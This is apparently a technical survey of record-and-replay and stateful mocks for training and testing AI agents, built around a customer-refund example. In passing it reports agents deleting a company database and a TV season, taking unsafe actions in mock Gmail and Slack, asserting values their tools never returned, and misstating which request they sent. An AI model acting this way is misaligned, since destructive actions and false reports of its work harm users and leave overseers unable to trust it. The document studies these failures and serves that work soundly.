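# Record-and-replay and mocking of stateful external APIs in agent environments

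## Why agents need stand-ins for live services

An AI agent is a language model that acts by sending requests to other software and reading the results, usually over many steps. Agents already answer customers, run cloud servers and edit databases, so developers have to train and test them on tasks where a mistake can cost money or destroy records. Doing that on the live service is rarely acceptable, so developers connect the agent to a *stand-in*, meaning anything that responds in the service's place. A stand-in may be a file of recorded responses, a program that imitates the service, or a second language model that writes the responses. Programmers tested ordinary software with recordings and imitations long before agents existed, and called these methods record-and-replay and mocking. Agents make the job harder because they choose their own requests, and eventually make one that nobody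 recorded or planned for.

### A refund, step by step

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes customer service as a natural setting for evaluating agents, since the agent has to talk to a person, look things up, follow business rules and take actions that change the service's state. Suppose an online shop runs such an agent, and a customer writes that her card was charged twice for one $40 order. The agent has three tools: one looks up a charge, one issues a refund and one sends an email. A *tool call* is one request from the agent to a service. It has a name and arguments (here, "look up charge" and a charge number) and returns a response (the amount, the date and whether the charge went through). The agent looks up the two charges, refunds one of them and emails the customer to confirm.

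An *episode* is the whole run, from the customer's first message to the end. Its *trajectory* is the sequence of messages, tool calls and responses. Episodes can be long. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) allowed up to 30 turns per episode in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated telecom, retail and airline support.

The refund and the email each have a *side effect*, a change that a tool call makes outside the conversation, while looking up a charge changes nothing. Stand-ins matter more for services whose side effects are hard to undo. A payment service moves money, and getting it back may need the recipient's consent. An email service sends messages that people can't unread. A cloud service creates and deletes the servers and storage that other people's programs run on. A database service overwrites records that the rest of a business relies on, and without a backup the old values are lost.

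A service is *stateful* if its response to a request depends on earlier requests, and *stateless* if it does not. A weather service is stateless because requesting the Oslo forecast does not affect later responses, although the forecast itself changes with the weather. The shop's payment account is stateful. A lookup shows the duplicate charge as paid before the refund and as refunded afterwards, and a second refund should fail. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives insufficient balances and expired coupons as examples of such failures, which a fixed store of saved responses misses.

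*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) reports that readily accessible APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of requests that services accept from other programs) are often simple and read-only, while complex services cause problems with deployment, authentication and stability. For *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 servers from a public registry of tools for language models, of which roughly 900 exposed at least one tool. They kept only the servers that were stateless, required no user login, had clear specifications and did something non-trivial, which left 240 servers with 993 tools. This filter suited their purpose, but it excludes services such as payment accounts and mailboxes, which are stateful and require a login.

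### What goes wrong on the live service

If the shop's developers trained the agent on the real payment account, every mistake would have real consequences. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), a news report, describes an agent that erased a company's database in nine seconds. Another report, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), describes one that reportedly deleted the whole final cut of a Swedish reality series. A training run would give thousands of chances for such mistakes to an agent that has not yet learned to avoid them.

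Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very harms that its testers want to forecast, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) instead tested six models on mock versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. The tasks included traps, such as protected emails that look like clutter. Even with instructions for each service and a list of safety rules in the prompt, the agents' rates of unsafe action ranged from 7 to 33 percent. On real accounts, those actions would have leaked or deleted real data.

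The number of calls is a separate obstacle. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, runs the agent through thousands of episodes and strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Lu and colleagues counted 124,765 tool calls in 16 evaluations of a small model and its training checkpoints, not counting calls made during training. Many services have outages and impose rate limits, which cap how many requests a client may send in a given time. *ParaAgent* (2026) also cites cost and privacy as reasons why live APIs are impractical for training.

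Unreliable tools measurably impair learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) inserted "tool not available" errors at random during training, then tested the agents without those errors. Low error rates made little difference, but at 10 percent, learning was slower and more erratic, and the final success rate dropped significantly. The paper attributes this to the agents completing too few episodes successfully to learn much from them.

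Comparing two runs is also hard when the service's data keep changing. Weather and stock tools return different outputs for the same input from one day to the next, so an answer that was right when the developers wrote a task can be wrong by the time they score the agent. With a stateful service, the agent also changes the data itself. Some training methods have the agent attempt one task several times and compare the scores; if the first attempt refunds the $40, the second starts from an account with nothing left to refund. A dummy account on the real service would protect customers, but the rate limits would still apply, and someone would have to reset the account before every episode. With a stand-in, the developers can save a copy of its whole state, called a *snapshot*, and restore it whenever they need to.

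### The dangerous moments come in the middle

A customer's opening message may be harmless, with the difficult moment coming later, perhaps when the agent has already refunded one charge and the customer insists that it was the wrong one and asks for the other. *PASTABench* (2026) argues that agents' risks tend to build up over several steps as the agent acts and its surroundings change, and seldom appear as a single harmful response. *AURA-Eval* (2026) locates the moment more exactly by marking two steps in each trajectory. The risk trigger is the step at which the user or the environment introduces risky information, for example through an email with a planted instruction. The execution point is the first action after the trigger in which the agent's decision takes effect, whether or not that decision is safe.

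Ordinary runs seldom reach a dangerous state that lies many steps into an episode. If the state is ten steps in, and the agent has an even chance at each step of staying on the path to it, about one episode in 1,000 will reach it (0.5 to the tenth power is 1/1,024). A training run of 5,000 episodes would then visit the state about five times. Real odds differ from step to step, and the steps are not independent, but the probabilities compound in roughly this way. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

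More training on whole episodes may not fix these moments by itself. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that such training did not consistently improve the quality of single actions. Its advantage was more pronounced in error states and in the later stages of long trajectories. The paper flags financial and database operations as a particular concern. For example, an agent may refund the wrong customer and send the money before it recovers from the error.

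One remedy is to start the agent at the dangerous moment. The developer prepares the earlier part of the trajectory, and the agent under training or test takes over at the step where it ends, called the *handover point*. The service must then be in the state that the prepared part implies, with one charge refunded and the other not. Setting up that state thousands of times is impractical on a live payment service but feasible with engineering work on a stand-in.

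### The kinds of stand-in

A *stub* returns a fixed, hand-written answer. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) uses stubs in its 132 customer-service cases. The agent writes a tool's name and arguments on their own line and receives a result written in advance for that case.

A *recording* is a stored set of real requests and their responses. *Replay* means answering a new request with a response from the recording. The replay software chooses which response to return by comparing certain parts of the new request, called the *match key*, with those of the recorded requests. A request with no match in the recording is a *miss*.

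A *stateful mock* is a program that imitates a service's interface and keeps its own database, so writes affect later reads. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) built mocks of Jira, a product for tracking work, and Confluence, a product for sharing documents. If an agent creates an issue in the Jira mock, it can retrieve that issue later. A reset restores the original data so that one episode cannot affect the next.

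A *model-based simulator* is a language model prompted or trained to write the response the service would have given. The simulator's prompt in *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) contains the API's documentation, the earlier calls with their simulated results, and the arguments of the new call.

| Stand-in | Where the answer comes from | Do writes affect later reads? | What it costs to build |
|---|---|---|---|
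| Stub | A fixed answer, written by hand | No | Little per answer, but someone has to write every answer |
| Recording with replay | A stored response from the real service | Only where the recording includes the later read and replay returns it at the right time | Little, given access to the real service and permission to make the calls |
| Stateful mock | Code and the mock's own database | Yes | A lot of engineering for each service |
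| Model-based simulator | Text from a language model | Only as far as the model keeps track of earlier calls | Little to set up with a prompt, more with training; every response costs a model call |

The table describes the drawbacks only roughly. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* describes simulators as scalable but unreliable, since they tend to invent answers and track state inconsistently. It finds that coded environments are deterministic but typically require extensive manual work. Li and colleagues needed 198 routes, each for a distinct kind of request, to cover their five services. Developers also combine the approaches. The environment in *ParaAgent* checks each request against fixed rules, caches real responses, and falls back on a language model trained on real request-response pairs.

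Any of these stand-ins can have high or low *fidelity*, which is how closely its responses and state changes match those of the real service. A stand-in can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a simulator might return a perfect-looking receipt for the refund but report the charge as still paid on the next call.

### Where the ideas come from

Software testers faced the side-effect problem long before language models existed. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, used the name "test double", after the stunt double in films, for anything that replaces a real component in a test. A tester may need one when the real component is unavailable, won't return the results the test needs, or would have undesirable side effects. Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, gives an example close to the refund agent. A program emails a customer when it cannot fill an order, and testers don't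 want it to email real customers.

Software testers and agent developers use the word "mock" somewhat differently. For Meszaros and Fowler, a stub supplies canned answers. A fake has a working implementation with some shortcut that makes it unfit for real use, such as an in-memory database. The tester programs a mock in advance with the calls it should receive, and the test fails if the program makes different ones. By these definitions, an imitation Gmail with its own database is a fake, but agent developers generally call it a mock, and the term "stateful mock" follows their usage.

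Meszaros also saw that a stub, besides keeping a test safe, lets the tester force a program down paths it might not otherwise take. One variety, the Saboteur, returns errors on purpose. Putting an agent at a handover point extends that idea. He also warned that a program with a test double runs in a different configuration than in production, and advised running at least one test without the double, which is hard to arrange for an agent that issues refunds.

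Record-and-replay reached agent developers through libraries for testing web software. VCR, a Ruby library, saves each web request and its response to a file called a cassette the first time a test runs. On later runs it returns the saved response and sends nothing over the network, so the test is fast and works offline. According to rOpenSci's *vcr* (2018), the library dates from 2010, and programmers had ported it to 15 other languages by 2018. The Python port, VCR.py, has a setting that raises an error on any new request. Its page, *Automatically mock your HTTP interactions to simplify and speed up testing*, recommends this setting for code that makes potentially dangerous requests. The error is useful in an ordinary test suite because the programmer wrote the requests, so a new one probably means that something has changed, whereas an agent can have good reasons to make a new request.

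### Recording the service, or recording the model

"Replay" has another meaning in tools for debugging and auditing agents, where the stored material is often the language model's own output. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) calls the word overloaded in *NovaFabric*, which describes a system that records agent runs as evidence. In September 2026, the system's "mocked" mode replayed only the model's stored outputs. The replayed runs made no live calls to a language model in any of 10 scenarios, but their tool calls still went to live systems, except that a guard replaced tools above a permitted level of side effect with dry-run stubs. Only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads ran to completion, and he traced the failures to the missing tool responses. His October 2026 report, also titled *NovaFabric*, describes an update in which mocked replay serves recorded tool results as well.

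*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes saving the tool results from a real investigation, giving them to a new model, and comparing the new model's conclusions with the original ones at each step. The paper contrasts this with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, whose "time travel" feature resumes a saved run against live systems.

Training an agent requires a recording of the service's responses rather than the model's outputs. If the model's outputs are replayed from a file, the agent repeats its earlier actions, and there is no new behaviour to reward or correct. The model therefore has to run live while the developer controls the service's responses, but a live model can make requests that the recording does not contain.

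## Recording real responses and matching new requests to them

Whether a request is a miss depends on what the developers recorded and how the replay software compares requests. A mistake in either can cause misses unrelated to the agent's behaviour or, worse, a match that returns the wrong answer.

### Where to intercept the traffic

When the shop's agent issues a refund, the model writes a tool name and arguments. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, passes them to a function that sends a web request to the payment service. Developers can record at any of these points.

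The simplest choice is a wrapper around each tool function that saves its arguments and result. The agent writes those arguments and reads those results, so the recording is easy to play back to an agent. However, developers can miss a function. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) has them mark each function with a one-line annotation, and any call they forget to mark runs live during replay, so an unmarked refund function would move real money. A wrapper also saves the result after the function has reformatted it, so changing the reformatting code may mean recording again.

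A network proxy sits between the agent's process and the internet. In the design described on agrepl's *Getting Started* page, a single command starts a local proxy, makes the agent's process trust the proxy's certificate so that the proxy can read encrypted traffic, and saves every web request and response. Developers don't change the agent's code. The proxy also records details that a wrapper hides, such as headers and status codes, but it misses a tool that only reads a local file. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that one tool call can become several web requests through retries, redirects or streaming. Someone has to group these requests again before the recording matches what the agent did. Some traffic may also bypass the proxy, and a tuning script from Speedscale, a vendor of traffic-replay software, counts this traffic separately from hits and misses.

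Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for tool requests and responses, so one interceptor can handle every tool that uses the protocol. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* wraps each MCP server in a proxy that logs every request and response to a file the agent cannot alter. The proxy misses web requests that an agent runs from the command line, so the paper adds a logger for shell commands and a watcher for file changes. The shell logger saves each command before it runs, so its log can show that a call bypassed the proxy but contains no response to replay.

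The paper gives a good reason not to rely on the agent's own account of its calls. An agent may report a search in the Montreal region when it actually sent a request for Ashburn. A recording built from that report would pair Ashburn's data with a request for Montreal.

Developers can also put a proxy in front of the language model. Model APIs are stateless, so the harness resends the whole conversation on every turn, including the latest tool results. OrcaReplay can therefore record the entire loop from this one proxy. The proxy works better for recording than for replay, because it can answer in place of the model but cannot stop a refund request that reaches the payment service without passing through it.

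Wrappers are probably the best fit for the refund agent, with outbound network access blocked during replay so that an unmarked call fails instead of reaching the payment service.

### What a recording has to contain

The engineering blog post *Deterministic Replay* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends storing each tool call's function name, arguments and complete response, including errors, timeouts and partial results. The failed calls are often the most useful part of the recording because they let an agent practice handling uncertain outcomes. When a refund request times out, for example, the money may or may not have moved, and an agent that retries without checking could pay the refund twice.

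Gaps in the data matter for the same reason. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, requires recorded responses to keep the missing values, conflicts and errors of the real data. In one of its test cases, two data centres had to supply 600 kilowatts between them, but the record for one was missing. A common programming shortcut turned the missing record into a zero, and the program reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts that nobody had verified. If a recording replaces missing values with zeros, every replay will contain the same error.

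The blog post also recommends storing timestamps, random seeds and a step number for each event. The agent needs the timestamps to interpret the responses. Suppose the shop allows refunds for 30 days and the developers replay a March recording in December. If the agent sees the December date, it will correctly refuse the refund, and the rest of the recording will be useless. The replay therefore has to supply the March date as well as the March responses.

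The service's starting state is harder to capture. A response such as "this charge has already been refunded" could reflect a refund earlier in the episode or one made last week by a human colleague, and the recorded calls alone may not settle which. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, who built a system for replaying failed runs of multi-agent systems, define a recording as

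S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

where T is the task, s₀ the starting state, c the configuration, G a graph of which events depend on which, O the order in which they happened, and R the recorded requests and results. They guarantee a faithful reconstruction only if the surrounding software behaves deterministically and someone resets, isolates or restores any outside state that matters.

A shop cannot copy a payment company's whole database, but before the episode begins it can make read-only requests, such as looking up the customer's charges and earlier refunds, and save the results as a partial s₀. Even a simulated service can have state that is easy to overlook. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which saved states omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence. The paper also compares reconstructed runs by printed output, database contents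 and the grader's verdict, and finds that the amount of agreement depends on which of these it checks.

### Removing secrets without breaking the links

A recording of real traffic contains passwords, access tokens and customers' details. Tools commonly remove the headers that carry credentials. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (January 2026) describes a recorder that strips the Authorization and X-Api-Key headers before saving. Removing headers doesn't clean the request and response bodies, where most personal data will be. Scanners that search for known patterns catch only some of the sensitive data. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists passwords, database connection strings and personal data in general among the things his own scanner misses.

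Deleting the personal data would damage the recording. Suppose a lookup returns two charges, ch_501 and ch_502, and the agent refunds the second. If the developers replace both IDs with "REDACTED", neither a person nor the replay software can identify which charge the agent refunded. The developers should instead replace each real value with a made-up one and use the same replacement everywhere. For example, ch_502 could become ch_902 in the lookup, the refund, the email and the customer's opening message. During replay, the agent reads ch_902 in the lookup and writes it in its refund request, which then matches the recording.

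SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* applies a similar idea to a dataset of coding sessions. It replaces blocks of text with hashes, short codes computed from the content, so anyone can see where two requests in a session share the same opening text without being able to read it. A plain hash would protect charge numbers poorly, because an attacker could hash every possible number and compare the results. A secret lookup table avoids this. Names and numbers inside free text are the hardest to replace, because customers misspell and abbreviate them.

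The software must also apply any such clean-up to new requests before comparing them with the recording. dream_http_client, a web-request library, supports this with a single transformation that runs before both storage and matching.

### The match key as a function

Suppose the recording holds requests q₁ to qₙ with responses r₁ to rₙ. A match key is a function K that turns a request into a value, usually a short string. Given a new request q, the replay software looks for a recorded qᵢ with K(qᵢ) = K(q) and returns rᵢ. K therefore determines which requests count as the same.

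The strictest matching rule compares requests byte for byte, so K(q) is the request itself. An extra space or a different field order causes a miss, even when the request means the same thing.

Normalised matching first rewrites the request into a standard form, for instance by sorting the fields and dropping those that don't affect the answer. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) uses the tool's name and a hash of its arguments as the key. Mockzilla, a tool for imitating web services, lets developers choose which fields to match on. Its key is a hash of the request type, the address pattern and the chosen fields in alphabetical order.

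Neither choice can handle a stateful service alone, because looking up ch_902 before and after the refund produces identical requests that need different responses. Adding an occurrence number solves this case by giving the *k*th request with a given key the *k*th recorded response for that key. Bernstein, a tool with a replay mode for agent runs, handles repeated model calls this way.

The occurrence number can also replace most of the key. Chawla and Koul give the *k*th call to a function that function's *k*th recorded response, whatever the arguments, and their count check does not detect reordered calls to different functions. The extreme version returns all responses in one fixed order. This fails in an example from *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, where a prompt change leads the agent to fetch the policy before the customer's submission instead of after it. The order doesn't matter to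 the task, but the replay returns the submission when the agent asks for the policy. The paper's remedy is to match on normalised arguments and the simulated session state, regardless of order.

Luan and colleagues instead require each request to match the recording in both position and normalised content, and they end the replay at any mismatch. This makes sense for reproducing one particular run. But an agent in training will often do harmless things in a different order, and this rule would end many of its episodes unnecessarily.

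### One refund, requested twice

Suppose the agent refunds ch_902 during the recording and makes the same decision during a replay a month later. The requests might compare as follows.

| Field | Recorded request | New request | Should the match key include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | ch_902 | ch_902 | Yes |
| Amount | $40.00 | $40.00 | Yes |
| Time sent | 3 November, 10:14:07 | 3 December, 16:40:52 | No |
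| Idempotency key | 7f3a | c91e | Only whether it is new or repeated |
| Tool-call ID | call_a8 | call_k2 | No |
| Reason | "duplicate charge" | "customer charged twice" | Usually not |

An idempotency key is a random token that stops a retried payment from running twice. If the service receives the same token again, it returns the first result. The tool-call ID links a request to its response in the conversation. Docker's recorder normalises these IDs before matching because OpenAI generates new ones for each request. Under exact matching, any one of the last four rows would make this refund a miss, even though the agent did exactly the same thing as before.

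Developers can remove some of this variation at its source. In Nakajima's system, components may not read the clock or generate random identifiers directly. Instead, they take the time from the recorded event and the identifiers from a generator that produces the same sequence on every run. This works for values the surrounding software adds, but not for those the model writes, such as the reason for the refund.

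If matching ignores the idempotency key, a retry and a deliberate second refund look identical, but the real service would return the original receipt for the retry and should return an error for the second refund. Renaming the keys in order of first appearance preserves the distinction. The first key in an episode becomes "token 1", a retry carries "token 1" again, and a second refund carries "token 2".

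Ignoring too many request fields when matching is more dangerous than ignoring too few. In requests-cache's *Request Matching* guide, excluding one parameter makes three different requests share a single stored response, as intended. Mockzilla treats addresses that differ only in an identifier as the same unless the developer adds that identifier to the key. If the address contains a charge number, an agent could refund the wrong customer, receive the success message recorded for the right one, and score well for it.

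Wrong matches count as hits, so a high hit rate does not rule them out. Developers can look for them by grouping the recorded requests by key. If two requests share a key but received different responses, either the key omits a detail that affects the response or the service's state changed between the requests.

Developers still have a reason to loosen the matching key, because models often word their arguments differently from one run to the next. Kelly (2026), in *AI Agent Reproducibility*, summarises a study by Abel Yagubyan, who ran six older models ten times each on 19 tasks with simulated tools. On average, repeated runs scored 0.87 for similarity in the sequence of tools but only 0.69 for consistency in the arguments. The differences in arguments had no measurable relationship with whether the run was correct. A key that requires identical arguments would therefore produce many misses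 in runs that were going well. However, developers have to set the key separately for each tool, and probably for each field, because the wording of a search query can vary harmlessly but a charge number can't.

Changing the key later can invalidate existing recordings. When Bernstein's developers added the model provider and two settings to its key, recordings made under the old key no longer matched any requests, and users had to record again. Storing the full redacted request alongside the key would let developers compute a new key without repeating the calls.

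### What agrepl's perfect score measures

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports the cleanest result for this kind of replay. Its tool, agrepl, uses the proxy design described above. During replay, it blocks all outbound network access and answers each request from the saved run. The paper defines its match key as a function, K(s), and proves that replay is deterministic. A separate comparison distinguishes meaningful differences in HTTP headers from noise, since some headers vary with the network infrastructure between the agent and the service. Across 250 replays of five workloads, replay fidelity was 1.0, and the median time per step was 98.3 percent lower than in live runs.

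Because agrepl records the language model's responses as well as the services', these replays did not run a live agent against recorded services. The agrepl repository calls replay "a lookup, not a re-execution", and agrepl's *Debug AI agents with deterministic replay* page recommends replaying the same model response while the developer improves the code that handles tool calls. The agent's decisions came from the file, so its requests should match the recorded ones, apart from noise of the kind in the refund table.

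The score of 1.0 therefore shows that agrepl can reproduce a finished run exactly, which is valuable for debugging. It does not measure how closely a stand-in matches the real service. *Proof of Execution* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own system, where replay fidelity means consistency with the recorded context and implies nothing about the outside world at the time of replay. The score also does not test what happens when the agent makes a new decision. The large time saving is to be expected, since replay reads a file instead of waiting for a model and a remote service.

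Results differ when the model runs live. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a replayed model chooses the same action rather than guaranteeing that it will, because hosted models can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce 536 failed runs at that setting. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the same failure 68 percent of the time. Keeping the earlier steps as recorded and running the rest live raised this to 81 percent.

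### Giving a new model the old model's results

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* presents mock replay, a method of testing a new model on an old model's tool results. In the paper's example, an agent investigates a database outage. It first confirms that the database's network name resolves correctly. It then checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections on each machine, and finds that the one on the third machine is down. Two further checks show that the cause was the machine running out of memory.

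At each step, the recording stores why the agent made the call, what the tool returned, what the agent concluded and what it decided to do next. Developers can then check the new model's conclusions against this record. The paper describes a plan to replay 50 past incidents and count how often the new model's final diagnosis matches the recorded one, but it reports no results yet.

The old model may also produce different results when the same run is replayed. ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, advises developers to replay an unchanged run before testing any change. If the old model reaches a different diagnosis in 10 percent of its replays, a similar rate from the new model is weak evidence that the models differ.

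Mock replay tests how a model interprets evidence that another model chose to collect. This is a fair test for an investigator that only reads data, if both models would want roughly the same evidence. A better model might have checked the listeners first because the error message pointed to them. In replay, it would still receive the result of the network-name check first, and the comparison would not measure its ability to skip that check.

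*The Replay Gap* (2026) shows that logged runs can poorly predict what happens when one model takes over from another partway through a task. It compared predictions from complete logged runs of two models on the same tasks with live runs in which the switch took place. Predictions based on the log of the model that took over missed all three successes in the live runs and predicted two others that did not happen. Five cases are few, and the method differs from mock replay, but both use a log of one path to judge a model that might have taken another.

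The problem is more serious when the tools modify state. Suppose the old model refunded ch_902 at its third step, but the new model would first ask the customer which order she means. Mock replay returns the recorded receipt to the new model, even though it never requested a refund.

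## What breaks when the agent leaves the recorded path

A recorded response reflects the account's history at the time of recording. If the agent acts differently during replay, that history should change, and some of the recorded responses will no longer match it. Luan and colleagues avoid this problem by guaranteeing replay only up to the step a developer changes, after which the tools run live. A refund agent can't switch to the live payment service partway through an episode, so its developers need to know which responses will be wrong and how the agent is likely to react.

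### A service as a state machine

A state machine is a system that has a current state and moves to a new one by fixed rules. For a payment account, the state *s* includes every charge, refund and balance, along with the date. If *q* is a request, two functions describe the service:

response: r = f(s, q)

next state: s′ = g(s, q)

Looking up a charge is a read, so the state update g leaves the state unchanged. A refund is a write, so s′ contains a refund that s did not. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) makes a similar split between the response channel, which is what the agent sees, and the effect channel, which is what happens on the server. The two can differ on a real service, as when a refund request times out after the money has moved. A replay has no effect channel, because the recording contains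 only responses r and nothing computes g.

The replay software therefore has to choose a response without knowing the state. Suppose a recorded request q₁ reached the service in state s₁, and a new request q₂ with the same match key would have reached it in state s₂. The replay is correct only if f(s₁, q₁) = f(s₂, q₂) for every such pair that the episode produces, so the response may not depend on anything outside the key. Chawla and Koul set the same condition for their tool and give clocks and databases as examples of hidden state that violates it.

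Replay that ignores state is often good enough for ordinary software tests. In *Opaque Service Virtualisation*, Versteeg, Grundy and colleagues (2016) describe a commercial tool that imitates company systems from recorded traffic without tracking their state, and they were somewhat surprised that it worked in many cases. Some services were stateless, some tests never sent two equivalent requests that needed different responses, and some tests measured speed or reliability, for which the content of the responses mattered little. A programmer can make sure that a fixed test script never repeats a request that needs a different response the second time, but nobody can guarantee this for an agent.

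Occurrence numbers solve part of the problem, and common tools have similar rules. By default, VCR returns each saved response only once, according to its *Playback repeats* page. Hoverfly, another tool for imitating web services, ignores duplicate requests when recording unless the developer turns on a stateful setting. According to Hoverfly's *Capture mode* page, that setting saves the whole series of responses and plays it back in order.

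A replay that chooses each response by counting earlier identical requests uses that count in place of the service's state. This works only while the agent's writes come in the recorded order relative to its reads. Suppose the recorded agent looked up a charge, refunded it and looked it up again. A new agent that looks it up twice before refunding will receive "refunded" the second time, although the real service would still show the charge as not refunded. The agent may reasonably conclude that a colleague has already refunded the customer, and skip the refund.

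Developers can instead make the write trigger the change. In an example from Hoverfly's *Stateful simulation* page, a delete request sets a booking's state to "Deleted", and later reads return a "not found" error. WireMock's *Stateful Mocking and Scenarios* page describes a to-do list that is empty until the test posts an item. In both cases the developer writes a small part of g by hand, and it covers only the changes they thought of.

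### An $80 refund and three departures

Suppose an $80 charge covers two $40 shirts. The customer writes that one arrived torn and asks for a refund. In the recording, the agent looked up the charge, refunded the full $80 and emailed the customer.

| Step | State before | Request | Response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 paid, $0 refunded | Look up charge | "$80 paid, $0 refunded" | Unchanged |
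| 2 | $80 paid, $0 refunded | Refund $80 | "Refund of $80 succeeded" | $80 paid, $80 refunded |
| 3 | $80 paid, $80 refunded | Email the customer | "Sent" | The customer has the email |

The recording contains only the request and response columns. Assume the match key is the tool name, charge, amount and recipient, with no occurrence number. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a canned list of responses is insufficient when the agent asks different questions, so the developers also need a rule for misses. Here a miss returns an error. The grader gives 1 point if the log contains exactly one successful refund and a confirmation email to the customer.

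Now consider three new agents, each of which departs from the recording in one way.

| What the agent does | Response in the replay | Response from the real service | Likely next step in the replay | Score in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the charge again after refunding $80 | "$80 paid, $0 refunded" | "$80 paid, $80 refunded" | Refunds $80 again, and the replay reports success again | 0, because the log shows two refunds |
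| Refunds $40, the price of the torn shirt | Error: no recorded response | "Refund of $40 succeeded" | Tries $80 instead, or tells the customer that the refund failed | 1 if it refunds $80, 0 if it gives up |
| Asks a supervisor before refunding | Error: no recorded response | The supervisor's decision, perhaps "refund the torn shirt only" | Refunds $80 without approval, or stops | 1 if it goes ahead, 0 if it stops |

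All three agents could have scored 1 on the real service. In the replay, an agent can reliably score 1 only by copying the recorded agent, which refunded $40 too much without asking anyone.

Other replay settings produce different failures. With an occurrence number in the key, the repeated lookup in the first row becomes a miss, because the recording contains only one lookup. Some tools fill this gap automatically. According to its *Sequences* page, Hoverfly keeps returning the final response once a sequence ends, which here is still "$0 refunded". In the second row, leaving the amount out of the key would turn the miss into a hit, and the agent that asked for $40 would receive a receipt for $80. It might then try to reverse a refund that it never made.

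The supervisor's reply is harder to simulate because no record in the payment service determines it. Even a perfect copy of that service could not produce the reply, so someone has to write it or have a model generate it.

Real services sometimes make a refund seem to vanish too, so the agent in the first row doesn't necessarily deserve its zero for not being suspicious. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call this delayed visibility, where a write succeeds but a read immediately afterwards reaches a copy of the data that hasn't yet received the update. The agent should usually wait and look again. In this replay, it will get the old value however long it waits, so it can't learn that waiting works.

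The grader can't correct for the replay's errors by checking the account's final state, because a replay doesn't maintain an account. The grader has only the log, where an error in the replay looks like an error by the agent.

### A catalogue of failures

The refund example contains several kinds of failure, and others appear once an agent uses more than one service. Each leaves a different trace in the log.

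| Failure | Example | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Missing response | The agent asks a supervisor, and the recorded agent never did | An error from the replay software, or a successful call with an empty result |
| Read that ignores an earlier write | The charge still shows $0 refunded after the refund | A successful write, followed by a read with the old value |
| Identifier that exists in one service but not another | The order system issues return number R-12, but the payment recording knows only R-09 | An identifier in one service's response, followed by "not found" or a miss from another |
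| Write that should fail but succeeds | The second $80 refund goes through | Two successes for an action that can happen only once, or refunds that exceed the charge |
| Wrong order or count | The charge shows as refunded before the agent has refunded it | A response that reflects an event missing from the episode so far |
| Wrong clock | A refund receipt carries a date before the customer's complaint | Timestamps that run backwards, or a status that changes with the number of checks instead of the time elapsed |

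A missing response does more harm when it looks like a success. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents that assert values their tools did not return. It separates signalled failures, such as a timeout, from unsignalled ones, in which the call reports success but the content is null, empty or cut short. That distinction accounted for almost all the variation it observed. Replay software that returns an empty result when it has no recorded response therefore risks hiding the gap in the recording.

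Identifier failures usually come from combining recordings. A developer might record the order system on Monday and the payment service on Tuesday, or replay one service while a mock plays the other. Each stand-in can be internally consistent and still contradict the other, because a write to one real service would have caused a write to the other. The state s in the equations above therefore has to cover all the services together.

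Chawla and Koul give evidence that replay can hide a write that should fail. They took six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount was set to the order number, and wrote a guarded version of each faulty tool. When they replayed every result, their test gave the faulty and guarded tools the same verdict in all six cases, because replay returned the recorded unsafe result for both. They had to run the tool itself to see a difference. Their software also does not yet re-raise recorded exceptions during replay, so developers should check that a refund that failed in the recording also fails in replay.

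Clock failures are easy to overlook because a sequence of saved responses can look like passing time. Hoverfly's *Capturing a stateful sequence of responses* page uses the example of a service that returns the current time, which on replay advances once per request. If a refund's status was recorded as "pending" and then, three days later, as "complete", an agent that checks twice in a second will see it complete, while one that waits three days and checks once will see it pending.

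Software can look for some of these traces. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derived rules from normal runs or public data, for example that prices are positive and that the net payment equals the total of the items. On the harder workflows of ToolMaze, a benchmark that disrupts agents' tools, the detector flagged 79.6 percent of silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.39 percent of clean results. Detection fell to 46 percent for kinds of faults that the rules did not anticipate.

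However, these rules compare each result only with the call that produced it. A stale lookup would pass, since "$80 paid, $0 refunded" is a valid response to a lookup. Catching it requires a rule that spans several calls, such as "the refunded amount in a lookup must equal the sum of the successful refunds so far". Developers who wrote enough such rules would have written most of g.

### How often an agent stays on the recording

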